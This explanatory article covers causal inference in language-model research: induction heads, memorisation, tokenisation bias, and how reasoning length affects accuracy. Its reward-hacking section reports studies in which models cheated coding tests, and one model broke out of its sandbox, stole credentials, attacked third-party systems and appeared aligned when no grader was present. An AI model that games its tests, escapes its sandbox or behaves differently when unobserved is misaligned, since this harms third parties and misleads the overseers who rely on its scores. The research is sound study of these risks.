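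new *k*ⱼ = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own α during training, and the function σ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Since every key now carries information about the preceding token, one layer is enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it.

The one-layer result is good evidence against the rival explanation, because a one-layer model cannot combine layers. It is weaker evidence about induction heads themselves, since the new keys could help any mechanism that relies on the previous token. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. They consider the experiment weak evidence about large models, where the change made less difference.

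The strongest evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers removed attention heads from trained models and measured in-context learning again. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Most language models also have MLP layers, which process each token separately, and in-context learning can arise from attention and MLP layers working together, so the effect of removing a head is harder to interpret. Heads that do similar jobs can also mask each other's importance when researchers remove one at a time. The researchers did not ablate the full-scale models.

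Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later work has filled in a little of the right-hand column. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using synthetic token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it may have had some other way of doing the task. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect, so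 the damage did not come simply from removing parts of the network.

The position of the bend also depends on the training recipe. In a simplified Transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples the time. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore not a fixed requirement for in-context learning, just as the compute threshold on MMLU shifted when researchers fine-tuned the models.

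### Reward hacking and misalignment

Reinforcement learning has produced a more worrying pair of curves. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, earning the reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit with a success code before the tests can fail it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The hacking might have caused the misbehaviour, or long reinforcement learning might have produced both.

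Anthropic has not released the model or its training tasks, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). They gave two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that mentioned them. The researchers averaged the rates of misaligned answers over six tests.

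They also repeated the reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. This control shows what the same training does without the hacking, which a plot against training steps can't show. In the version with synthetic documents, Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned than its control. Olmo 7B had higher scores, but the difference from its control was less clear because the control had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Some of the rise during training may therefore have been unrelated to hacking.

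The two Olmo models each had two runs with different random seeds.

| Olmo run, synthetic documents | Average over six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The 7B model's rate of framing a colleague varied by 26 points across random seeds, so a single run would have been a poor guide. The framing test also supplied about 85 per cent of the first run's average score, so calling that score a measure of broad "misalignment" overstates what it covers.

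Other results further weaken the link between hacking and misalignment. When Golechha and colleagues combined the synthetic documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack and its misalignment score fell significantly. The documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. In the version with prompts, the control included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Some of the hacking runs had no such penalty, so they differed from the control in both the hacking and the penalty. The team concluded that hacking led to misalignment only inconsistently.

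Closing the loopholes removes both the hacking and anything the model might infer from it, so it can't separate their effects. A technique called inoculation prompting still lets the model hack and changes only the training prompt, which now says that hacking is allowed. If hacking itself teaches bad behaviour, this permission should make no difference. If the harm comes from learning to break rules, permission should reduce it, because the model is no longer breaking any.

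Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six prompt framings, from a request to hack to a statement that hacking was misaligned. The model learned to hack with all six, and soonest with the request. At any given step, the runs therefore differed in how much the model hacked as well as in the framing. For most of their experiments, the researchers sensibly tested a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked. The framing had some effect on misalignment, but they describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's. These runs also used a KL penalty, and later runs suggested that misalignment is more common without the penalty, so there may have been little of it for a better prompt to prevent.

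Experiments with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, gave a clearer result. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added instructions such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to training examples that already showed the bad behaviour. In all four of their settings, models picked up less of that behaviour and still learned most of the intended skills. This is good evidence that framing changes what a model learns from the same examples. It does not establish that hacking causes wider misalignment, because the instructions reduced how much models learned the bad behaviour shown in the examples.

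Anthropic later studied the question at much larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked third-party systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

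That contrast is stark, but it reflects everything that changed during a large amount of reinforcement learning, presumably including the model's skill at long technical tasks. Training the same checkpoint on the same environments with the loopholes closed would show how much the hacking contributed. The model's written reasoning suggests that hacking was a cause, since it placed a strong emphasis on satisfying the grader. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents.

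They also found that the model appeared aligned in tests that lacked a clear grader or a harmful way to earn a high reward. A plot of scores from such tests against training steps would probably have shown little change while the model was becoming willing to attack other people's computers.

### Causal estimates from a single run

Separating hacking from the rest of training took several runs. One run is enough for some other questions, because researchers can compare parts of the training data that were treated differently. They compare these parts at the same checkpoint, after the same number of steps at the same learning rates, so training time does not confound the comparison. For the same reason, this approach cannot measure the effect of training for longer.

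Memorisation suits this approach well. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define it as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. One could simply compare predictions for training texts and held-out texts, but the two groups may differ from the start, for example because developers often remove duplicates only from the training data. Lesci and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, a standard method in economics:

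effect = (trained texts after − trained texts before) − (held-out texts after − held-out texts before)

Suppose the average log-probability of the trained texts rises from −2.9 to −2.5 and that of the held-out texts from −3.0 to −2.8. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Comparing only the final values would give 0.3, because the trained texts started 0.1 higher. The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that the trained texts would have improved as much as the held-out ones if the model had not trained on them. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

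Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, while the smallest had no lasting memorisation. Text from the end of training left the strongest traces in the final checkpoint. They suspect this is because the learning rate is low by then, so later updates overwrite less. They cannot confirm this, because the learning rate changed along with a text's position in training.

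Another design uses an arbitrary cutoff. A tokeniser splits text into subwords from a fixed vocabulary, which developers commonly build by ranking candidates and keeping, say, the first 32,000. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model gives a string of characters a higher probability because the string has its own token. Strings with their own tokens are generally more common, so comparing them with all other strings would be misleading. But candidates just above and just below the cutoff are very similar. The method, called regression discontinuity, fits a trend on each side and attributes any jump at the cutoff to inclusion in the vocabulary. It assumes that without the cutoff, predictions would vary smoothly with rank.

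In a model with 57 million parameters, strings in the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those outside it. The difference of 2.88 nats means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. With 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. Strictly, these figures apply only to strings near the cutoff.

In the same study, the tokenisation effect dropped early in training, then grew as the 57-million-parameter model's predictions improved. But when Lesci and colleagues compared models with different vocabulary sizes, the better models had smaller effects. A trend seen in a single run therefore may not hold when models improve for another reason, such as a different vocabulary size.

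Researchers who control the training data can insert the treatment themselves. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and ran ten experiments at once by altering 1.8 per cent of its 210 billion training tokens. In one experiment, they added benchmark questions with the correct answers. Compared with clean questions, the model's accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher on questions repeated 4 times and 19 points higher on those repeated 144 times. If the inserted questions are chosen at random, the two groups should be equally hard on average, so this design does not require parallel trends or a smooth ranking. It still relies on the assumption that the inserted questions do not affect accuracy on the clean ones.

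Controlling the data is not enough if the treatment depends on the outcome. In another of the ten experiments, an algorithm tested the model on some invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often they would appear from then on. This method worked, and the final model answered 25 per cent of questions about the facts correctly. But such an algorithm repeats facts more when the model scores poorly on them, so a plot of repetitions against accuracy could slope downwards even though repetition helps, much as patients on the highest doses of a drug are often the sickest.

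### Interference between examples

König and colleagues consider interference a central threat to all these designs and note that it has received little discussion. Interference means that treating one item changes the outcome for another. It occurs in vaccine trials when vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours. It is hard to avoid in a language model because every training example updates the same weights, which the model also uses for the untreated items.

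Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a checkpoint on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 percentage points. Suppose similar spillover occurred in an experiment where inserting some answers raised accuracy by 20 points on those questions and by 6 points on the clean ones used for comparison. The researchers would report an effect of only 14 points. If the inserted material made the model worse at the clean questions, they would report too large an effect.

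Interference affects estimates differently in different study designs. Training on one news report may help a model predict a held-out report about the same event. Difference-in-differences subtracts this shared gain, leaving what the model learned about the particular text. This suits a study of copying, but it understates how much the model learned from the text overall. In a tokenisation study, giving "hello" its own token means the pieces "he" and "llo" appear less often in training. The model may then get worse at other words built from those pieces, including some just outside the vocabulary, which would make the jump at the cutoff too large.

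Bordt and Pawelczyk also devised a test for interference between experiments. They call experiments independent if the distribution of each one's outcome doesn't depend on which others are in the run. To check this in advance, they trained a checkpoint for a few steps with about 1 per cent of the data taken from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all ten. They repeated this for each experiment and then for all of them together. No experiment had a statistically significant effect on another, and the combined run gave results similar to the separate ones. Such a short test could miss interactions that build up slowly, and it did not suit the experiment on verbatim memorisation.

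Comparing the altered model with the original OLMo-2-1B gives a more direct check, because the original was trained in a separate full run on the same data in the same order, apart from the experiments. On 10,000 benchmark questions not used in the experiments, the original scored 55.51 per cent and the altered model 55.15. The difference is within sampling error, so any overall spillover onto those questions was small. Few large models have a matching second run that would allow this comparison.

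## Reasoning length and accuracy

The length of a model's reasoning is one of the easiest inputs to experiment on because researchers can vary it without training the model again, which few developers can afford to do with a large model. They can run a trained model twice on the same question, stopping it early in one run and letting it continue in the other, and compare the answers.

Many plots of accuracy against reasoning tokens involve no such experiment. They sort traces by natural length, the length a trace reaches when nothing constrains it, and show the accuracy at each length. These plots can mislead. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, and the model reasons for 2,000 tokens on each of them and gets 90 per cent right. On the other half, which are hard, it reasons for 8,000 tokens each and gets 40 per cent right, but it would get only 20 per cent right if stopped at 2,000.

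| Invented accuracy | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2,000 tokens | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 90% | 40% | 65% |

Among the natural traces, the short ones are right 90 per cent of the time and the long ones 40 per cent. Difficulty confounds this comparison, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning and are also more often answered wrongly. A limit of 2,000 tokens would lower the score on the whole test from 65 per cent to 55, though an analyst who saw only the natural traces might conclude that long reasoning does harm and that the limit would help. In Pearl's notation, P(right | 8,000 tokens) is 40 per cent, while P(right | do(limit of 8,000 tokens)) is 65 per cent.

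Real models show the same link between difficulty and length. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) ran eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On every test, the problems with the lowest accuracy had the longest traces.

### Budget forcing in s1

The best-known experiment on reasoning length found accuracy both rising and falling with length on the same model and test. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reproduce the gains from longer reasoning that OpenAI had reported for its o1 model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

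Budget forcing controlled the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning reaches a set limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, so the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. To make the model continue, the software suppresses that marker and adds "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After "Wait", it reread the question and found the third.

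For comparison, the researchers also selected traces by length, rerunning each question until the model happened to produce a trace under the limit. This took an average of 655 attempts at the strictest limit of 3,500 tokens. In a third method, they stated a limit in the prompt. They tested all the methods on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME and summarised each method by the average slope between every pair of settings.

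| Method | Runs that kept to the limit | Average slope | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | +15 | 56.7% |
| Selecting traces by length | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |
| Stating a token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Stating a limit and enforcing it | 100% | +13 | 40.0% |

Imposing a longer length raised accuracy, but selecting longer traces lowered it. Question difficulty cannot explain the negative slope, because all 30 questions stayed in the comparison at every limit. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that how well the model starts affects both length and accuracy. They think a model that finds the right approach immediately writes a short trace and usually gets the answer, while one that starts badly backtracks and rechecks its work, producing a long trace and often a wrong answer. On one question they examined, the model went straight to the correct approach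 and got the answer right under a limit of 4,000 tokens, but backtracked a great deal and got it wrong under a limit of 8,000.

Selecting short traces therefore selects traces that started well. Cutting a trace off doesn't change its start, but it removes the chance to recover from a bad one. The researchers also used a temperature of 0 for budget forcing, so the model always picked the most probable token, and a temperature of 1 for selection, which made its choices more random. This difference could affect the level of the scores, but it is unlikely to explain why the slopes have opposite signs, because each slope compares runs at a single temperature.

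The stated limits failed because the model could not count its own tokens. When the researchers limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. This is like a drug trial in which many patients ignore the prescribed dose. If outcomes are plotted against the dose patients actually took, whatever made them take more or less can confound the result. Once the researchers enforced the limit, the slope changed from −24 to +13.

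The evidence that a model benefits from reasoning past the point where it would normally stop is weak. Adding "Wait" repeatedly raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The researchers also compared two other versions of the model, which scored 53.3 and 50.0 per cent on the same questions, and found a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −13 to +20 points. On larger tests, adding "Wait" twice left the score on 500 MATH problems at 93.0 per cent and produced four more correct answers on the 198 GPQA questions. The gains on AIME levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

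### Comparing traces for the same question

Other models show the same reversal. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, several smaller models trained on its output, and two other reasoning models. They sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. The longest traces were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate, and on harder tests they were sometimes less accurate. In every model and test, when the model had answered the same question both correctly and incorrectly, its correct traces were shorter on average. Yet limiting the models to fewer than 16,000 tokens clearly lowered their accuracy on 90 AIME questions.

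Comparing traces for the same question removes difficulty as a confounder, but not whether a trace happened to start well. *To Think or Not to Think* (September 2026), which also has this limitation, measured the length of each trace relative to the correct traces for the same question. Accuracy varied little with length on easy questions, which the model nearly always got right, and on the hardest, which it nearly always got wrong. On questions the model solved some of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct traces. The method may have produced part of this peak, because correct traces cluster around their own average by construction and incorrect ones need not.

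Agarwal and colleagues found that whether longer reasoning traces are more accurate can depend on the model. To reduce the effect of difficulty, they used only problems that had both short and long traces, and divided them into an easier and a harder half. DeepSeek-R1's short traces were more accurate in both halves. Qwen3-32B's short traces were more accurate on the easier problems (75 per cent against 63), but its long traces were more accurate on the harder ones (45 per cent against 22). Difficulty still varies within each half, which should make long traces look less accurate, so Qwen3-32B's result on the harder problems is more notable.

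They attribute the contrast to training. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method with a known length bias, while Qwen3's developers used a different method. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it comes largely from one model, Qwen3-32B. The other two models they grouped with it gained only 5 points and 1 point from long traces on harder problems, and one of them had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output.

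### Cutting reasoning short and extending it

Budget forcing combines two treatments. The experimenter cuts traces off to get the points on the left of the curve, and makes the model continue after it would have stopped to get the points on the right. A single curve can hide this difference.

The effect of cutting depends on how many traces are still unfinished at the limit. If *T* is the natural length and *L* the limit, then

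accuracy at *L* = P(*T* ≤ *L*) × (accuracy of finished traces) + P(*T* > *L*) × (accuracy of traces cut off at *L*)

In the invented example, a limit of 2,000 tokens gives 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55 per cent. Raising the limit improves accuracy as long as interrupted traces give worse answers than they would if they finished. The curve must flatten once the limit exceeds nearly every trace's natural length. A rising curve of this kind shows that interruption lowers accuracy, but not what would happen if the model reasoned for longer than it normally does.

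Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separated the two treatments and found that cutting reasoning short accounts for most of the s1 curve. He compared s1 with other models on the 2024 AIME, including two Qwen2.5 models not trained on long reasoning traces. Accuracy rose with the limit on reasoning length in all four models that he could cut short. One of them was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fine-tuned to make s1, so the fine-tuning was not needed to produce a rising curve.

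The two Qwen2.5 models began to lose correct answers when interrupted only about 100 tokens short of what they had needed, but s1 still answered some problems correctly with a third of its original trace, because it often reached the answer early and then tried other solutions. The models other than s1 ignored a simple instruction to stop, so Wu changed their system prompt to require an answer without any explanation. This weakens the comparison, because the new instruction may have caused some of the accuracy loss in those models.

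Extending the reasoning had little consistent effect. After the fourth "Wait", s1's score fluctuated because its answer to one problem kept changing. Wu then ran the other models several times with two "Wait"s each. Three each gained one to three correct answers over all their runs, and the fourth's score did not change. After the first "Wait", between 70 and 99 per cent of answers stayed the same, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would check its work and then repeated its previous response word for word.

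Zeng and colleagues went much further, prompting models to continue 40 times. Two models became steadily less accurate, while three others improved at first and then fluctuated. In every model, fewer than 10 per cent of wrong answers became right. The two models declined because they changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Prompting a model to reconsider can improve its accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

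### Why forced reasoning can lower accuracy

Tests with more questions show more clearly how accuracy changes when reasoning gets long. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On 1,320 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 82.2 per cent with its normal 385 tokens. Its score rose to 87.3 per cent at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000. The standard error of each score is about one point, so both the rise and the fall are too large to be noise. The other models and tests gave curves of the same general shape.

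The researchers explain the curve by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified model, answers are numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve centred on the best answer. If *d* is the distance between the two centres and *v* is the sum of their variances, then

expected reward = exp(−*d*²/(2*v*)) / √(2π*v*)

The expected reward is largest when *v* = *d*². When the model's answers cluster tightly around a wrong value, spreading them out brings some closer to the right one, and the expected reward rises. Once *v* exceeds *d*², the answers are so scattered that most miss. If the answers already centre on the right value, any extra spread makes them worse.

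To test this, Ghosal and colleagues sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers are more varied. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning lengthened from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. They conclude that the early gain in accuracy is largely an illusion, caused by randomness rather than better reasoning.

Adding "Wait" raised the model's accuracy by 5 points, so "illusion" is the wrong word for the gain. A user who needs correct answers benefits whatever the mechanism. The mechanism is less certain than the effect. Adding "Wait" changed both the entropy and the accuracy, so their moving together does not show that one caused the other. The model also got most GSM8K questions right from the start. Under the bell-curve model, more spread should only lower accuracy on those questions, so the early gain would have to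 come from the rest.

A direct test would increase the spread without adding reasoning, for example by raising the temperature. Wu did this for another purpose, and accuracy fell sharply in three of his four models. But he used a temperature of about 2, high enough to produce some nonsensical output, so a lower temperature would make the test fairer.

Accuracy may also decline because the model has to take into account more accumulated text. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) forced two small models to keep producing new thoughts but let them refer back only to the question, their first attempt and the shortest of their later thoughts. Across five reasoning tasks, accuracy stayed fairly stable at lengths where ordinary budget forcing made it fall. Generating many tokens is therefore not harmful in itself, at least in these models. The experiment does not show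 which change kept accuracy stable, because the method removes old text, favours short thoughts and renumbers the positions of the remaining words all at once.

How a model uses its reasoning tokens can matter more than how many it uses. Ghosal and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question in two ways. One long trace with repeated "Wait"s lowered accuracy by 11.8 points compared with normal reasoning, while a majority vote over many independent traces raised it by 10.1 points. The comparison somewhat favours the second method, because voting reduces the effect of random errors. Still, the two methods differed by about 22 points with the same number of tokens, so the effect of 16,000 reasoning tokens depends on how they are used, as does the effect of more training compute.

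### Similar curves with different causes

Natural and forced reasoning lengths sometimes give similar accuracy curves, but one curve does not necessarily confirm the other. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two models with 32 billion parameters to reason for up to 16,000 tokens and report that accuracy on 60 AIME questions peaked at 12,000. In traces that one of the models wrote without forcing, accuracy also fell with length, from 54.2 per cent at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3 per cent at 12,000–16,000, closely matching the forced traces. They take this as confirmation that the decline is not an artefact of budget forcing.

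According to the paper's appendix, the naturally long traces came mostly from harder problems, so they would be less accurate even if length did no harm. Difficulty can't explain the decline in the forced runs, because those used the same questions at every length. The two curves could therefore match even if their causes are unrelated.

Zhou and colleagues' figures also contain discrepancies. They used a temperature of 0, so each of the 60 questions should be either right or wrong at each length, but the reported peak of 55.8 per cent would mean about 33.5 correct answers. They also report that 118 answers changed from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong as the token limit rose from 2,000 to 16,000. That is a net gain of 80 correct answers on a 60-question test, whereas their accuracy figures imply a gain of about 10. Until they explain these discrepancies, their estimates of the best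 reasoning length should carry little weight.

Rising curves can be just as ambiguous. Wu compares the s1 curve with one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces grew longer and accuracy improved as it learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The two plots look similar, but the s1 curve shows the same model under different limits, while the R1-Zero curve shows different training checkpoints. In R1-Zero's case, training may have produced both the longer traces and the higher accuracy.

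One test would be to limit a late checkpoint to the reasoning length that an early one used. If it kept most of its advantage, training must have improved something besides length. If it lost the advantage, the extra length was probably necessary. But this test would be biased, since a model that has learned to work through a problem over 10,000 tokens may be only partway through its plan at 2,000. A model trained to answer within 2,000 tokens would use them differently. Meta's Muse Spark compressed its reasoning when training penalised thinking time, which suggests that models can learn to work within a shorter limit.

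Interrupting a model's reasoning, asking it to be brief and training it to be brief are therefore different interventions, and they can have different effects on accuracy at the same number of tokens. Budget forcing experiments estimate the effect of interruption, but a company deciding whether to train its next model to reason for longer needs to know the effect of training.

### Differences between tasks

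Most of these experiments used mathematics, where a model can check and correct its work in a way it can't when recalling a fact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without access to a search engine. They increased the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, a token budget or the word "Wait" added to prolong it, depending on the model. Accuracy mostly stayed flat. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort and was no more accurate.

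Among the exceptions, Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on one test when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048. The smallest budgets often cut off their reasoning, so this gain came from letting them finish. GPT-5 improved by a few points from low to medium effort on questions that require combining several facts, but did not improve further at high effort.

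Wrong answers often became more common even where accuracy was flat. This could happen because the researchers told most of the models to answer "I don't know" unless they were sure. On one test, the share of questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points at higher effort, and 95 per cent of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In one trace, the model first wrote that someone had received an award "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and finally expressed fair confidence in the date, which was wrong. A plot of accuracy alone would not show this effect, since declining to answer and answering wrongly both count as failures.

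Zhao and colleagues argue that this has a theoretical basis. If a question asks for an arbitrary fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, more computation cannot add information the model lacks. That is correct, but a model may contain a fact and fail to produce it on the first attempt, and longer reasoning might then help retrieve it. The flat results suggest that longer reasoning seldom helped in this way with these models and questions.

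Models from late 2026 also show differences between tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models at low and high reasoning effort on 544 questions that most people find easy. It grouped the questions into sets of four variants and ran each question six times. Its main score is the probability that a model gets 16 answers in a row right, four for each variant in a set. This is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. If every answer were independent, a model that was right 99 per cent of the time would score 85 per cent, and one right 98 per cent of the time would score 72 per cent.

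| Model | Average reasoning tokens, low and high effort | Single answers right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 and 204 | 94.9% and 97.8% | 74.3% and 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 and 6,616 | 90.9% and 95.6% | 63.1% and 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 and 9,852 | 96.9% and 96.8% | 86.8% and 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 and 6,340 | 79.3% and 91.7% | 35.3% and 67.6% |

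Because each model answered the same questions at both effort settings, question difficulty is not a confounder. More effort made three of the models more reliable and had no measurable effect on the fourth, Gemini 4 Neon. This is probably because models use different amounts of reasoning at low effort. Neon already used 787 tokens at that setting, compared with 29 for Carbon, another Google model, so it may have already reasoned enough for easy questions. The benefit of more reasoning shrank quickly for Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older Google model, whose strict score rose from 8.0 per cent with no reasoning to 36.6 with about 1,000 tokens, but only to 44.7 with about 3,500.

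The average effect also varies widely by type of question. With more effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3.1 points on questions about images. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 28.5 points for following constraints and 1.9 points for counting objects in a picture. Kelly and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps models catch mistakes in a procedure. It helps less when a model has misread the image, much as it cannot supply a missing fact.

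Some models depart from this pattern. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained almost 20 points on image questions and Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14, but the estimates for individual models are imprecise because there were only 51 groups of image questions. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately used easy questions, which they chose because earlier models sometimes failed them. Extra reasoning could keep helping up to far greater lengths on research-level mathematics, where a solution may take many thousands of tokens to write down.

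## Reasoning length and safety measures

Researchers also plot safety scores against reasoning length, such as how often a model resists a malicious instruction or answers that it would accept being shut down. These plots have the same weakness as the accuracy plots, because whatever makes a trace long may also affect the score. In the s1 experiment, imposing a length and selecting traces by length gave opposite slopes on the same test. Later studies have used both methods on safety-related tasks.

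### Requested budgets and natural lengths

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes results worse, and tested nine models in two ways. In the requested-budget runs, the prompt gave Claude and the open models a number of thinking tokens, a keyword such as "think harder" and an instruction to use all the tokens. OpenAI's models ran at low, medium or high effort. The researchers asked each question three times at each budget and compared average accuracy between budgets. In the natural-length runs, the prompt did not mention a budget. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and averaged the accuracy at each rank.

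In one very easy task, the prompt told the model that it had, say, an apple and an orange, added one to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and then asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Another task used 200 logic puzzles that required the model to work out from a list of clues who lives where or does which job.

| Task and model | Accuracy with larger requested budgets | Accuracy of naturally longer traces |
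|---|---|---|
| Counting, Claude Opus 4 | Falls | Falls |
| Counting, DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Falls |
| Counting, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls |
| Puzzles, three Claude models and o3-mini | Rises | Falls |
| Puzzles, the other five models | No clear trend | Falls |

On the counting task, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer, both with requested budgets and at natural lengths. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent in its shortest traces to 30 per cent in its longest, but only at natural lengths. On the puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer natural traces, but the paper's summary table shows no clear decline with larger budgets for any of them. The main text, however, describes a pronounced decline for DeepSeek-R1 under requested budgets,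 which contradicts the table and the appendix.

Gema and colleagues conclude from the puzzles that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own reasoning length. The results also fit Muennighoff and colleagues' explanation for s1, that traces run long because they have gone wrong. Gema and colleagues noticed that in the longest puzzle traces the model tried one hypothesis after another, particularly when it was trying to resolve a contradiction. In a solvable puzzle, an unexpected contradiction means that an earlier deduction was mistaken. The error may therefore have come before the extra length, in which case stopping the model sooner would not have helped.

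The decline in Claude Opus 4 on the counting task is much better evidence of harm, because it appeared when the researchers set the budget as well as when the model chose the length. In the traces, the model considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use every number in the prompt, which may explain the decline. Similarly, when the model predicted students' grades from their habits, larger budgets made its predictions depend less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

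These tasks are not typical, because Gema and colleagues built most of them to expose such failures. They found no comparable decline on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which also contains distractors. When they replaced the probability sentences with remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Their results show that more reasoning can make a capable model worse at an easy task, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

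### Assigned and actual length

The requested budget is like the assigned treatment in a medical trial, and the number of tokens the model writes is like the treatment a patient actually takes. The experimenter chooses the budgets and tests every question at each one, so neither a question's difficulty nor a bad start to the model's reasoning can influence the requested budget. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the number of tokens written.

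Comparing the average scores at two budgets gives the causal effect of the request. Many readers want the effect of the tokens themselves, which takes a further step:

effect per token = (change in average score) / (change in average tokens written)

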